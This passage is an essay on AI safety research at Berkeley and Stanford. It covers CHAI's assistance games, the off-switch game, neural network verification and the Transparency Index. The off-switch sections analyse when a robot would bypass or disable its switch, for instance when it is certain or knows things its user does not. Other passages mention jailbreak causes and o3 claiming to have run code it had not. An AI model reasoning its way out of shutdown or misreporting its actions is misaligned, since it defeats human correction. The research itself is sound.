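### Russell's turn to AI risk

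Russell ended up at Stanford partly because it waived its application deadline for him. He was studying physics at Oxford when he applied to American graduate programs in computer science, and he hadn't realized that he had missed all their deadlines. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he recalled that his thesis research got him thinking about how machines can make good decisions when perfect ones would take impossibly long to calculate. He didn't mention anyone at Stanford who had made him worry about AI.

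Russell got the question that later worried him from a novel he read around the time he moved to Berkeley. In David Lodge's *Small World*, a young academic asks a panel of leading literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and they are taken aback. Russell says in *Human Compatible* (2019) that it struck him that someone could ask the leaders of AI what would happen if they succeeded. He and Peter Norvig put that question in the title of the last section of their 1995 textbook. The section mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. Russell came away from "The Big Picture", a workshop he ran in the late 1990s, thinking that most people in the field weren't interested in the long-term effects of major advances, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014).

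Russell writes that by the textbook's third edition, many people had begun to ask whether superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but they were mostly outsiders. By 2013 he was convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That August he joined a panel called "AI: what if we succeed?" at a large AI conference in Beijing, according to a notice from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015). Sebastian Thrun, the former director of Stanford's AI laboratory, was also on the panel. In November Russell tried out his ideas on a general audience at an art museum in London. He asked them to imagine that an alien civilization had announced it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and contrasted the panic that would follow with the mild response to the prospect of superintelligent AI.

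Russell was already on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when GiveWell's staff called him in February 2014. In May the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) reported that he had joined Stephen Hawking and two other physicists in calling for more research on AI's risks. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter asking researchers to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more powerful, and thousands of people signed it. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for money connected with the letter. The Future of Life Institute gave some of that money to Russell's group, and Open Philanthropy made a grant to launch CHAI in August 2016.

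So the money can't explain why Russell took up the subject, though it could explain how much he got done, because his group's first important papers on the subject came out in 2016, after the first grant. He had told GiveWell that the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework. He proposed bringing about a dozen researchers together for a week or two, and expected useful results to take a few years.

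According to the same notes, few of his colleagues had joined him because many AI researchers associated the subject with science fiction, some took warnings as an attack on their field, and most were busy with more immediate problems. Those pressures were presumably just as strong at Stanford. A professor with an endowed chair and the standard textbook to his name could ignore them without the risk to his career that a new assistant professor would probably have faced.

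### A machine that doesn't know what people want

In *Of myths and moonshine* (November 2014), Russell described the danger in mathematical terms. A system that optimizes an objective based on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values, which is disastrous if people care about one of them. For example, a machine whose only objective is to cut a factory's costs has no reason to keep the river clean. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

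Nobody knows how to write an objective that includes everything people care about. Russell came up with an alternative on the Paris Metro in the winter of 2014, while listening to a choral piece he was about to rehearse. He thought machines should exist to improve human experience and, since they can't know exactly what people value, should remain uncertain about it and keep learning. He later told Skeptic magazine that this uncertainty has to be permanent.

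The technical starting point was inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had proposed in 1998. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine gets a score and learns to raise it. In the inverse version, the machine watches someone's behavior and works out what score that person seems to be trying to raise. A household robot that sees its owner grind beans every morning can infer that she values coffee. Stanford had this technique too. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng developed an influential version there in 2004, and Abbeel later joined Berkeley's faculty and became one of CHAI's founding investigators.

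Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to align a machine with its owner (*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). The first is that a robot whose owner wants coffee might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by making its goal the owner's satisfaction. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the technique assumes people act as efficiently as they would if nobody were watching, but someone who wants to teach will slow down, explain things and show where the spare coffee is.

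They therefore described the situation as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Russell and his colleagues now usually call it an assistance game. Its definition has these parts:

- a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a reward function that depends on an unknown parameter, θ, which stands for what the human wants
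- a starting probability for each state and each value of θ
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less

The human knows θ and the robot doesn't, but both receive the same reward, calculated from the true θ. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although nobody programmed teaching or learning as a goal.

One of their examples shows why teaching matters. A human wants office supplies, and she values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She can make two items. The robot watches her and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if she did that with the robot watching, it would infer that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, a robot that knows she is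 teaching will infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second.

### The off-switch game

CHAI's best-known result applies this idea to shutdown. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In 2015 four researchers, three of them at MIRI, published a mathematical version of the problem. They tried adjusting a machine's goal so that it would accept shutdown, but at best made it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) took up the same problem and gave the machine a positive reason to leave the switch alone. This is good evidence that the rationalist community's ideas influenced CHAI's research.

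The robot in the game can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the robot knows only that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Switching off is worth 0. A perfectly informed, rational human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so proposing the action is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving its off switch working, since the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

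Real people sometimes block good actions and allow bad ones. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off only when e is below 3/7, or about 43%.

The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's reliability:

| Chance the action is good | Acting at once | Switching off | Deferring | Deferring is best while e is below |
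|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10e | never |

In the first case, a robot with a very unreliable human switches itself off, which is harmless. In the second, it goes ahead without asking. A robot certain that the action is good gains nothing by deferring to a human, even one who never makes mistakes, and loses something if the human sometimes does.

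Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to defer as the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative. When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] is how quickly that probability rises, on average, as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and the human responds more strongly to what is at stake. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the switch were triggered at random. If the human's choices don't depend on whether the action is good, the first term is zero and the robot has no reason to value those choices.

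Assuming a constant error rate is a little harsh on the human, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper's formula makes errors rarer as the stakes rise. With moderate noise in the 0.6 case, the human might wrongly block the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 12% of the time, and deferring would still be worth about 3.4.

A machine sometimes shouldn't defer, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would make the trip more dangerous. Designers also can't solve everything by adding uncertainty. A robot that is much less certain than the evidence justifies will keep asking about things it should just do, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

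### Objections and replies

The best-known objection is that the robot may not stay uncertain about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their result depends on the switch being the robot's only source of information about this. If the robot could learn it another way, it might disable the switch, learn what the human wants, and then decide what to do. In the 0.6 case, a robot that has found out whether the action is good can act or switch off accordingly and get the full 6 without asking. If the human is even slightly unreliable, the robot does better by not asking. Yudkowsky's circle calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

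Russell can reply that a machine should never reach that point, because people's preferences change and no one can observe them completely. He can also say that a machine that does know what people want does no harm by ignoring the switch. Both replies assume that the machine is learning in the right way. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) challenges that assumption. If a programmer gets a sign wrong, for example, a machine may treat harm as a benefit and resist correction while following its instructions perfectly. Other mistakes in its model of people could have the same effect. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell had proposed a check in which the machine tests how well its model predicts people's orders. Carey answered that this works only if the programmers got the check right too. I think this is the most serious objection, since the off switch matters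 most when the programmers have made a mistake.

Another objection came from CHAI itself. The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops that assumption and finds that a machine may bypass even a perfectly rational human. Suppose a machine has run a safety test whose result its user can't see. If the test went well, the machine may do better on average by acting at once, because a user who doesn't know the result would block too many good actions. This worry is realistic because very capable machines will probably know many things their users don't.

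CHAI has answered complaints about practicality more successfully. Assistance games are hard to solve, and the early methods assumed a perfectly rational human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that reduces the computation exponentially and doesn't need that assumption. In the paper's larger test problems, the robot still learned from the human's teaching.

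Researchers elsewhere have defended parts of the idea. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are less than fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The 3/7 limit shows that uncertainty alone isn't enough. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a machine that cares about human preferences would often accept shutdown, because a request to shut down is a warning that carrying on could be harmful. But this argument offers little reassurance if the machine is badly confused about those preferences or largely indifferent to them, which the paper concedes is possible.

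Companies build today's chatbots mostly by training large models on text and then on feedback about their answers, rather than as assistance games, and nobody can identify where such a model stores its uncertainty about θ. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses rewarding deference directly in training, which might make it a stable habit. Whether the habit would survive in situations unlike the training is an open question. Russell has sometimes claimed more in public than the mathematics supports. He told de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, that his principles are "guarantees that the software is beneficial to you", but the theorems hold only under assumptions that real systems may not meet.

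### Dragan, Steinhardt and Song

Anca Dragan came to alignment through robotics. She earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and was an assistant professor at Berkeley when CHAI opened. Her lab studies how robots can work with and around people, and has tested CHAI's central idea on real machines. In one experiment that Skeptic describes, a robot arm carries a coffee mug high above a table, and a student pushes the arm down because he is afraid the mug will break. An ordinary robot returns to its original path as soon as he lets go. A robot that is uncertain about its objective treats the push as information and carries the mug low the rest of the way. Controlling a superhuman machine would be far harder, but the experiment shows the idea working outside a mathematical model.

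Since 2024 Dragan has led AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind while keeping her title at Berkeley. In April 2025 she and lead author Rohin Shah, a CHAI graduate, were among those who wrote the company's long paper on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence. The paper covers deliberate misuse and systems that knowingly act against their developers' wishes. Berkeley can claim some credit for training the people involved, but the work is Google's.

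Stanford also produced people with these concerns, including Jacob Steinhardt. He was a Stanford doctoral student when he joined GiveWell's call with Russell in 2014. Two years later he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned worries about advanced AI into experiments researchers could run on existing systems. Berkeley's statistics department then hired him. Universities seldom hire their own new graduates, so his departure is weak evidence of Stanford's opinion of the subject, but it brought Berkeley one of the field's most promising young researchers.

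Steinhardt's group studies existing large models, including how to measure their abilities, why safety training fails and what goes on inside them. This work has little to do with assistance games. In 2023 he and two Berkeley colleagues traced many successful attacks on chatbots to two causes. Sometimes the instruction to be helpful conflicts with the instruction to be safe, and sometimes a model can handle requests, such as encoded ones, that its safety training didn't cover. He now also runs Transluce, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2024 to build tools for examining AI systems. In April 2025 Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run computer code when it had no way to do so.

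Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, was well established at Berkeley long before CHAI. Her best-known AI work is about attacks. In 2018 she and her colleagues showed that a few stickers on a stop sign could make an image recognition system read it as a speed limit sign. In 2025 her group released CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce 1,507 real security flaws in 188 software projects. Most of this work is AI safety in the broad sense, and a security group at Stanford could have done it without any interest in extinction risk. But Song signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and she and Steinhardt supervised Dan Hendrycks, who went on to direct the organization that published it.

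### Governance research at Berkeley

Berkeley also does a fair amount of work on AI governance, the field Stanford is known for. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, founded in 2015 in Berkeley's School of Information, has a program on AI security and policy. Its researchers wrote a guide for developers of general-purpose AI, first published in 2023 and updated in January 2025. The guide adds detail to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework. In 2025 they also recommended thresholds for risks that developers and governments should refuse to accept, including AI help with weapons and cyberattacks. This governance work addresses catastrophic risks, so it doesn't fit the usual contrast between the campuses.

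Berkeley's governance work is too large to treat as an exception. CHAI also has policy researchers. Brian Judge, a research fellow, is a political scientist who studies AI governance, and Michael Cohen, another fellow, has worked on regulation to prevent extinction as well as on the design of safe agents, according to CHAI. The two universities sometimes work together. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes, a Berkeley dean, were two of the three leaders of a group that advised California's governor on regulating the most advanced models and reported in June 2025.

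### How much depends on Russell

CHAI depends heavily on Russell. Of the seven research fellows on its staff page, five work with him or have him as their mentor. Conn reported that Open Philanthropy, when it announced CHAI's launch grant, described him as more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior, mainstream academic it knew of. If that was right, no other university had anyone like him in 2016. Berkeley had him because he had taken a job there 30 years earlier, when almost nobody was thinking about the subject.

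Russell also changed what other people at Berkeley worked on. Shah began his doctorate in 2014, working on software that writes programs, and joined CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that safe AI was important. Hadfield-Menell, now a professor at MIT, arrived in 2013, and CHAI says his research turned toward safety at Berkeley. Other former students and fellows work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR, or run nonprofits. At a university without such a group, Shah might have had nobody to supervise his research on safety.

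Not all of Berkeley's interest in AI safety came from Russell. Steinhardt was interested before he came to Berkeley, and Song's laboratory didn't depend on CHAI. A 2024 article in *Science* called for much stronger action on extreme risks from AI. Its 25 authors included five Berkeley professors (Russell, Dragan, Song, Abbeel and the computer vision researcher Trevor Darrell) and no one from Stanford. If Russell had never worked at Berkeley, it might still have had slightly more AI professors than Stanford who take the risk of extinction seriously, but they would have had no obvious center to join.

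Hiring has broadened Berkeley's work more than it has strengthened CHAI's original program. Steinhardt brought expertise in large models, which research on assistance games had largely not addressed. Two more recent arrivals on CHAI's faculty list, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, work mainly on health, inequality and public policy. Berkeley AI Risk, a discussion group, lists concerned scholars in about 40 departments and other campus units, including music and ancient Greek and Roman studies, but few of them can supervise a doctorate on controlling advanced AI. Russell has been on the faculty for 40 years, and Dragan and Steinhardt, the younger professors best placed to take over from him, both have demanding jobs outside the university.

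## What Stanford's faculty chose to study

Several of Stanford's AI faculty were working on safety by the time CHAI opened or soon after, but most of them studied systems that people were about to use, such as aircraft, cars and, later, commercial language models. They asked how these systems could fail and what the makers should tell the public. As a result, Stanford built a strong record in verification and governance but did rather little research on machines that escape human control.

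### Proving what a neural network will do

Much of the early research at the Stanford Center for AI Safety grew out of work in aviation. Mykel Kochenderfer, one of its directors, had worked on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft. The version for drones stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too big for the hardware on board. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about three megabytes. Engineers can't check a neural network entry by entry as they can a table.

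In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Kochenderfer, all then at Stanford, published Reluplex, a method for proving facts about such networks. Barrett, Dill and Kochenderfer were three of the four professors in the center's first brochure. Their research therefore came before the center, just as Russell's interest in AI risk came before CHAI.

A tiny network can show how such a proof works. It takes one number, x, between 0 and 1, and has two neurons. The first calculates 2x − 1 and the second calculates 1 − x. Each neuron outputs its result if positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. Suppose the total sets how sharply a drone turns and must never go above 1.2.

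An engineer could test a thousand values of x and find no problem, but there are infinitely many values in between. A quick calculation covers them all. Each neuron passes on at most 1, so the total is at most 2. That is true but too loose to be useful, because the two neurons never reach 1 for the same x. The engineer can do better by splitting the range at 0.5, where the first neuron switches on:

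| Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 − x | 1 − x, which is between 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2x − 1 | 1 − x | x, which is between 0.5 and 1 |

The total is at most 1 in both cases, so the limit of 1.2 holds for every x in the range, including untested values.

Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so the drone networks, with 300 neurons each, had up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Reluplex avoids most of this work by considering a neuron's cases separately only when it has to, so it can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. Within set ranges of distance and speed, the team proved that the networks they checked would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found a situation in which one network broke another of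 their rules, and a failed proof like this can give engineers an exact example to fix.

The proof covers only what the engineer wrote down. If a turn of 1.1 is enough to crash the drone, the drone still crashes even though the proof is correct. The proof also doesn't cover inputs outside the range. If a faulty sensor sends x = 1.5 to the little network, the total is 2. The guarantee can fail even inside the range, because a proof usually assumes exact arithmetic and computers round numbers.

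Systems that rely on cameras are even harder to verify, because nobody can define mathematically the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers usually prove something much weaker, such as that tiny changes to the pixels of one photograph won't change the network's answer. That proof doesn't cover a pedestrian in an unusual costume, which changes the image too much. Large language models are also far too big for complete proofs of this kind, since they have billions of adjustable numbers.

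When the center's researchers can't prove that a system is safe, they look for ways it could fail. In a method called adaptive stress testing, which Kochenderfer helped develop, an algorithm varies the conditions in a simulation, such as sensor errors or the movements of a pedestrian. It earns a reward for causing a crash, and a bigger one if the conditions were fairly likely. Engineers get a list of the most probable ways for their car or aircraft to fail, though the method doesn't guarantee that the list is complete.

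For someone worried about extinction, the main difficulty with verification is writing the rule to be proved. "Never harm humanity" is much harder to express mathematically than "never turn more sharply than 1.2." Verification can show that a machine meets its specification, but Russell's research starts from the belief that nobody can write a complete specification of what people want. So although Stanford's verification researchers and Russell both like proofs, Stanford's methods apply best to systems whose requirements can be fully specified, and those systems worry Russell least.

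The Stanford Center for AI Safety's early aims fit this. Its founders wrote in the center's *Affiliates Program* brochure that they wanted to establish confidence in AI systems to help society adopt them successfully. The center has since added governance and the ways people work with AI to its research areas, but vehicles and robots still dominate. Of the 39 graduate students on its people page, two give alignment as their subject and four work on positioning or navigation for the Moon.

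### The foundation models report

Stanford's best-known work on language models began in August 2021 with *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a very long report by more than 100 researchers, nearly all at Stanford. They argued that these models had changed how developers build AI, and chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself but many applications can be built on it.

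The report is organized around two ideas. One is emergence, which means that models develop abilities nobody specifically designed. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. The other is homogenization, which means that many products come to depend on the same few models and inherit their flaws.

Both ideas bear on catastrophic risk. If abilities can appear unplanned, developers may not know what a model can do until after they release it, and a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures in many places at once. A few pages of the report deal directly with AI safety and alignment, including badly specified goals, catastrophic failures in unfamiliar conditions, and the control of systems that might match or exceed people across many tasks. The report describes the models of 2021 as possibly far from posing such dangers, but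 says that models this general made the old questions of AI safety more pressing.

Stanford's researchers took the arguments for existential risk seriously enough to include them in "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models". But they gave them only a few pages out of more than 200, alongside law, health care, education, inequality and the environment. CRFM has broadly treated the subject the same way since.

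Berkeley had plenty of its own skeptics of foundation models, and one of the sharpest early critics was the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik. Lambert (2023) recalls in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that Malik dismissed the idea as something like "floating castles in the sky." Malik objected that language models had no grounding in the physical world, and he thought Stanford was making too much of them.

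CRFM then turned to measurement. In 2022 its researchers released HELM, a large set of tests that compared 30 language models on accuracy, fairness, toxicity and several other qualities. A year later they also began to score the companies that developed the models.

### How the Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a roughly yearly score out of 100 for how much an AI company tells the public. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) justified the index by saying they feared AI companies were following the example of social media companies, which had revealed little about how they moderated content or shared data until after serious harm had occurred.

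The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 concern what goes into a model, including its data, computing power and water use. Another 30 concern the model itself, such as its size, its abilities and the tests its developer ran. The remaining 36 concern what happens afterward, including who uses the model and whether employees who report problems have any protection.

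For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies to write a report answering each question about their main model. When a company declined but seemed too important to leave out, the team wrote its report from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two team members then scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company saw its provisional score and could object or publish more information. This stage raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

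One indicator is whether a company discloses its risk thresholds. To earn the point, a company has to explain when a risk would be too high for release, when it would require extra safety checks, and when it would be low enough for normal use. A general promise to take safety seriously presumably wouldn't count. A company would come much closer to earning the point by stating that it will not release a model that gives substantial help with building a biological weapon, and that it will add safeguards at some lower level of help. Seven of the 13 companies earned the point. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI were among those that did not.

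A company earns the point by disclosing its threshold, whatever that threshold is. A company that would release almost anything could earn it by clearly admitting this, while a much more cautious company that kept its rules private would not.

### What the scores show

| Edition | Companies | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 (Amazon) | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 (Adept) | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow) |
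| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) | 95 (IBM) |

In 2023 the team used only public information. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the project, told Fortune (2023) that the team had expected low scores but that companies had disclosed even less about data and computing power than it anticipated.

For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same questions but asked companies, for the first time, to submit their own reports. Fourteen of the 19 companies they approached agreed. On average, each disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added about 14 points to the average score. This is good evidence that the index made companies more open, at least while the team was requesting reports.

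The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team changed most of the indicators. Of the 100, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine were unchanged. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in broad terms, such as "text generation," but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. In its summary of the results, Stanford HAI cautioned readers to keep the new criteria in mind.

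The list of companies also changed, which explains most of the 17-point drop in the overall average. The nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points on average, from 55 to 49. The five developers that left the index after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

Some companies became more secretive. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. OpenAI stopped saying which company supplied its computing power. But IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and that of Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Companies were also less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of those the team contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% the year before.

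### Criticisms of the index

Lambert and three co-authors published the most detailed criticism within days of the first edition, on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that builds AI models openly. They argued that the index mostly measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Their main example was BLOOM-Z, which a large international collaboration had built in public. The index gave BLOOM-Z 53 points and OpenAI's GPT-4 48, although OpenAI had refused to reveal GPT-4's size, data or training method. By their own count, BLOOM-Z deserved 85. They had an interest in the result, because they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had.

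Part of the gap came from questions that make little sense for a research project. BLOOM-Z lost points because its developers hadn't explained how they handled users' data, although anyone could download the model and run it privately. The index team replied that developers could earn those points by stating that they did not store or sell such data. Lambert and his colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might later ask about.

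The critics also complained that releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and its training data was worth only three points out of 100. The index team answered that releasing weights helped a developer on six indicators. But GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six points. The critics had the stronger argument, since outsiders can check far more about a model they can download than about one they can only read about.

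But the second edition, in 2024, weakens the charge of bias against open research, because the top scorer was StarCoder, another model from an open collaboration, which earned all 32 points for disclosing what went into it. In 2025, the team also addressed some of the complaints. Evaluations now count as reproducible only if the developer publishes the code and prompts, and a developer that rents computers can earn the energy points by naming the supplier that has the figures.

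Another objection was that companies with enough staff could raise their scores by writing documents nobody needed. The 2025 results partly support this. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports were written by the Stanford team averaged 25. Wan and colleagues found that almost all of IBM's answers copied the format of the examples the team had sent out. But the companies that cooperated were also somewhat more open on six items that anyone can check, such as whether the model's code is available. IBM also gave out real information, including the sources of its licensed data, which no other company disclosed.

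IBM also has partnerships with CRFM and HAI. Wan and colleagues disclosed this and said it had no effect on the scores. Google, another partner, scored only 41, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism.

### Whether transparency helps with existential risk

About a fifth of the 2025 indicators would interest someone worried about losing control of AI. They include outside testing before release, protection against theft of the model, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results when the models came out. Only three showed how well their safety measures worked.

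The index has also led companies to disclose new information about security, which matters because a developer can't control a model once it is stolen. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their models' weights found that 11 had published nothing about how they did it. By the end of 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index had described their protections, some because the Stanford team asked.

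But the index's total score is a poor guide to danger. Disclosing water use counts as much as disclosing protection against theft. IBM got full marks on risk, and its reported evaluation covered harms such as explicit content, discrimination and leaks of personal information. Those are reasonable things to test, but they have little to do with whether people could control a much more capable machine. IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, while GPT-4 cost hundreds of millions. In general, the developers that probably use the most computing power disclose the least about it, so the index has the least information about the models that matter most to someone worried about extinction.

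Openness can also conflict with safety. Google told the index team that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help rivals and "bad actors" work out how it builds its models. Google has an obvious commercial reason to say this, but anyone who fears a race to build dangerous AI also has some reason to want some training methods kept private. The conflict is much weaker for risk thresholds and test results, which help outsiders judge a model but not build one.

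Other groups have used companies' disclosures to judge the substance of their safety plans. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares these plans with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Even a company that copied all its rivals' best practices would score only 54%. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports similar findings for six companies. Three scored 90% for describing their risk thresholds in words, but four scored zero for stating in numbers how much risk they would accept.

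These graders could not have done their work if the companies had kept their plans secret. Stanford's transparency research therefore helps people worried about existential risk, mainly by giving them material to examine. Deciding whether a company's threshold is safe takes a different kind of research, and more of that has come from Berkeley and independent organizations.

### HAI and public policy

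HAI's most widely read publication is the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI that began in 2017. Unlike the Transparency Index, it doesn't score companies. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) has nine chapters, on subjects from technical performance to medicine and public opinion. Reported AI incidents reached a record 362 in 2025. AI agents' accuracy on a test of using ordinary computer programs rose from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, close to the human level of about 72%. HAI says it aims to provide unbiased data, and people on any side of the argument about extinction can use figures like these.

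HAI also tries to influence policy directly. It runs courses on AI for congressional staff, and from 2020 its directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, campaigned for a national computing resource so that universities could afford to do AI research. They worried that a few companies would control the technology, which is also one of CRFM's concerns. The government started a pilot of the resource in 2024.

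Stanford's most important contribution to the debate over open models is probably the idea of marginal risk. In February 2024 Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Bommasani, Liang and many others published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that the right question about an open model is how much danger it adds to what already exists. Their test has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would do what.
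2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defenses deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models make it worse.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A chatbot adds almost nothing to the risk that a terrorist will make a biological weapon if it only recites facts, however alarming, from a library book, but it may add a lot if it can spot the mistake in a failed experiment. When Kapoor and his colleagues applied the test to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some steps, so the evidence was too weak to show how much risk open models added.

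The test usefully corrects studies that count any frightening answer as proof of danger, but it has weaknesses. If each new model is compared only with the last one, small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any release failing the test. Waiting for evidence is risky because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The test also suits misuse by people better than loss of control, because no existing technology is comparable to a machine that pursues its own goals.

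Some of the authors are at Berkeley, including Dawn Song and Alexander Wan, the first author of the latest Transparency Index.

### What Stanford's leading figures have said

The clearest early statement came from a panel that Stanford hosted. The first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, published in September 2016, days after CHAI opened, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind." The panel's members thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. Most of them worked elsewhere, including the chair, Peter Stone of the University of Texas, so this was closer to the mainstream view in AI than to a Stanford view. The finding was also only about an imminent threat, which Russell didn't expect either. A second panel, in 2021, wrote more about dangers, but emphasized disinformation, discrimination and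 people's tendency to trust AI too much.

Andrew Ng has been much more dismissive. In March 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu and a member of Stanford's faculty, he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars." He knew Russell's research well. He had earned his doctorate at Berkeley, and in 2000 he and Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, the technique that became the starting point for assistance games.

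Ng reconsidered the question in June 2023, after hundreds of researchers signed the statement on extinction. He asked people to explain how AI could cause extinction, and discussed it with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent signatories. They agreed that researchers should try to reach a common view of the risks. Ng wasn't persuaded, and in October he told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they didn't want to compete with open models.

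Li has been more measured. In November 2023 she told The Guardian that she was "more concerned about the risks that are here and now", such as disinformation and job losses. In February 2025 she argued that policy should rest on "science, not science fiction".

Li and Russell took opposite sides on a California bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as a model helping to create weapons of mass destruction. Russell signed a letter supporting the bill. Li wrote in Fortune that it was well meant but would hurt universities, small companies and open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September and asked Li to advise him on what to do instead, along with Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes and former Stanford law professor Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar.

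In their final report, published in June 2025, the three leaders and their co-authors showed more concern about extreme risks than Li's public remarks might suggest. They said lawmakers should consider dangers nobody has yet observed, and pointed out that no one needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. They didn't endorse the most extreme predictions, but wrote that if those predictions are right, the consequences of doing nothing now would be very serious.

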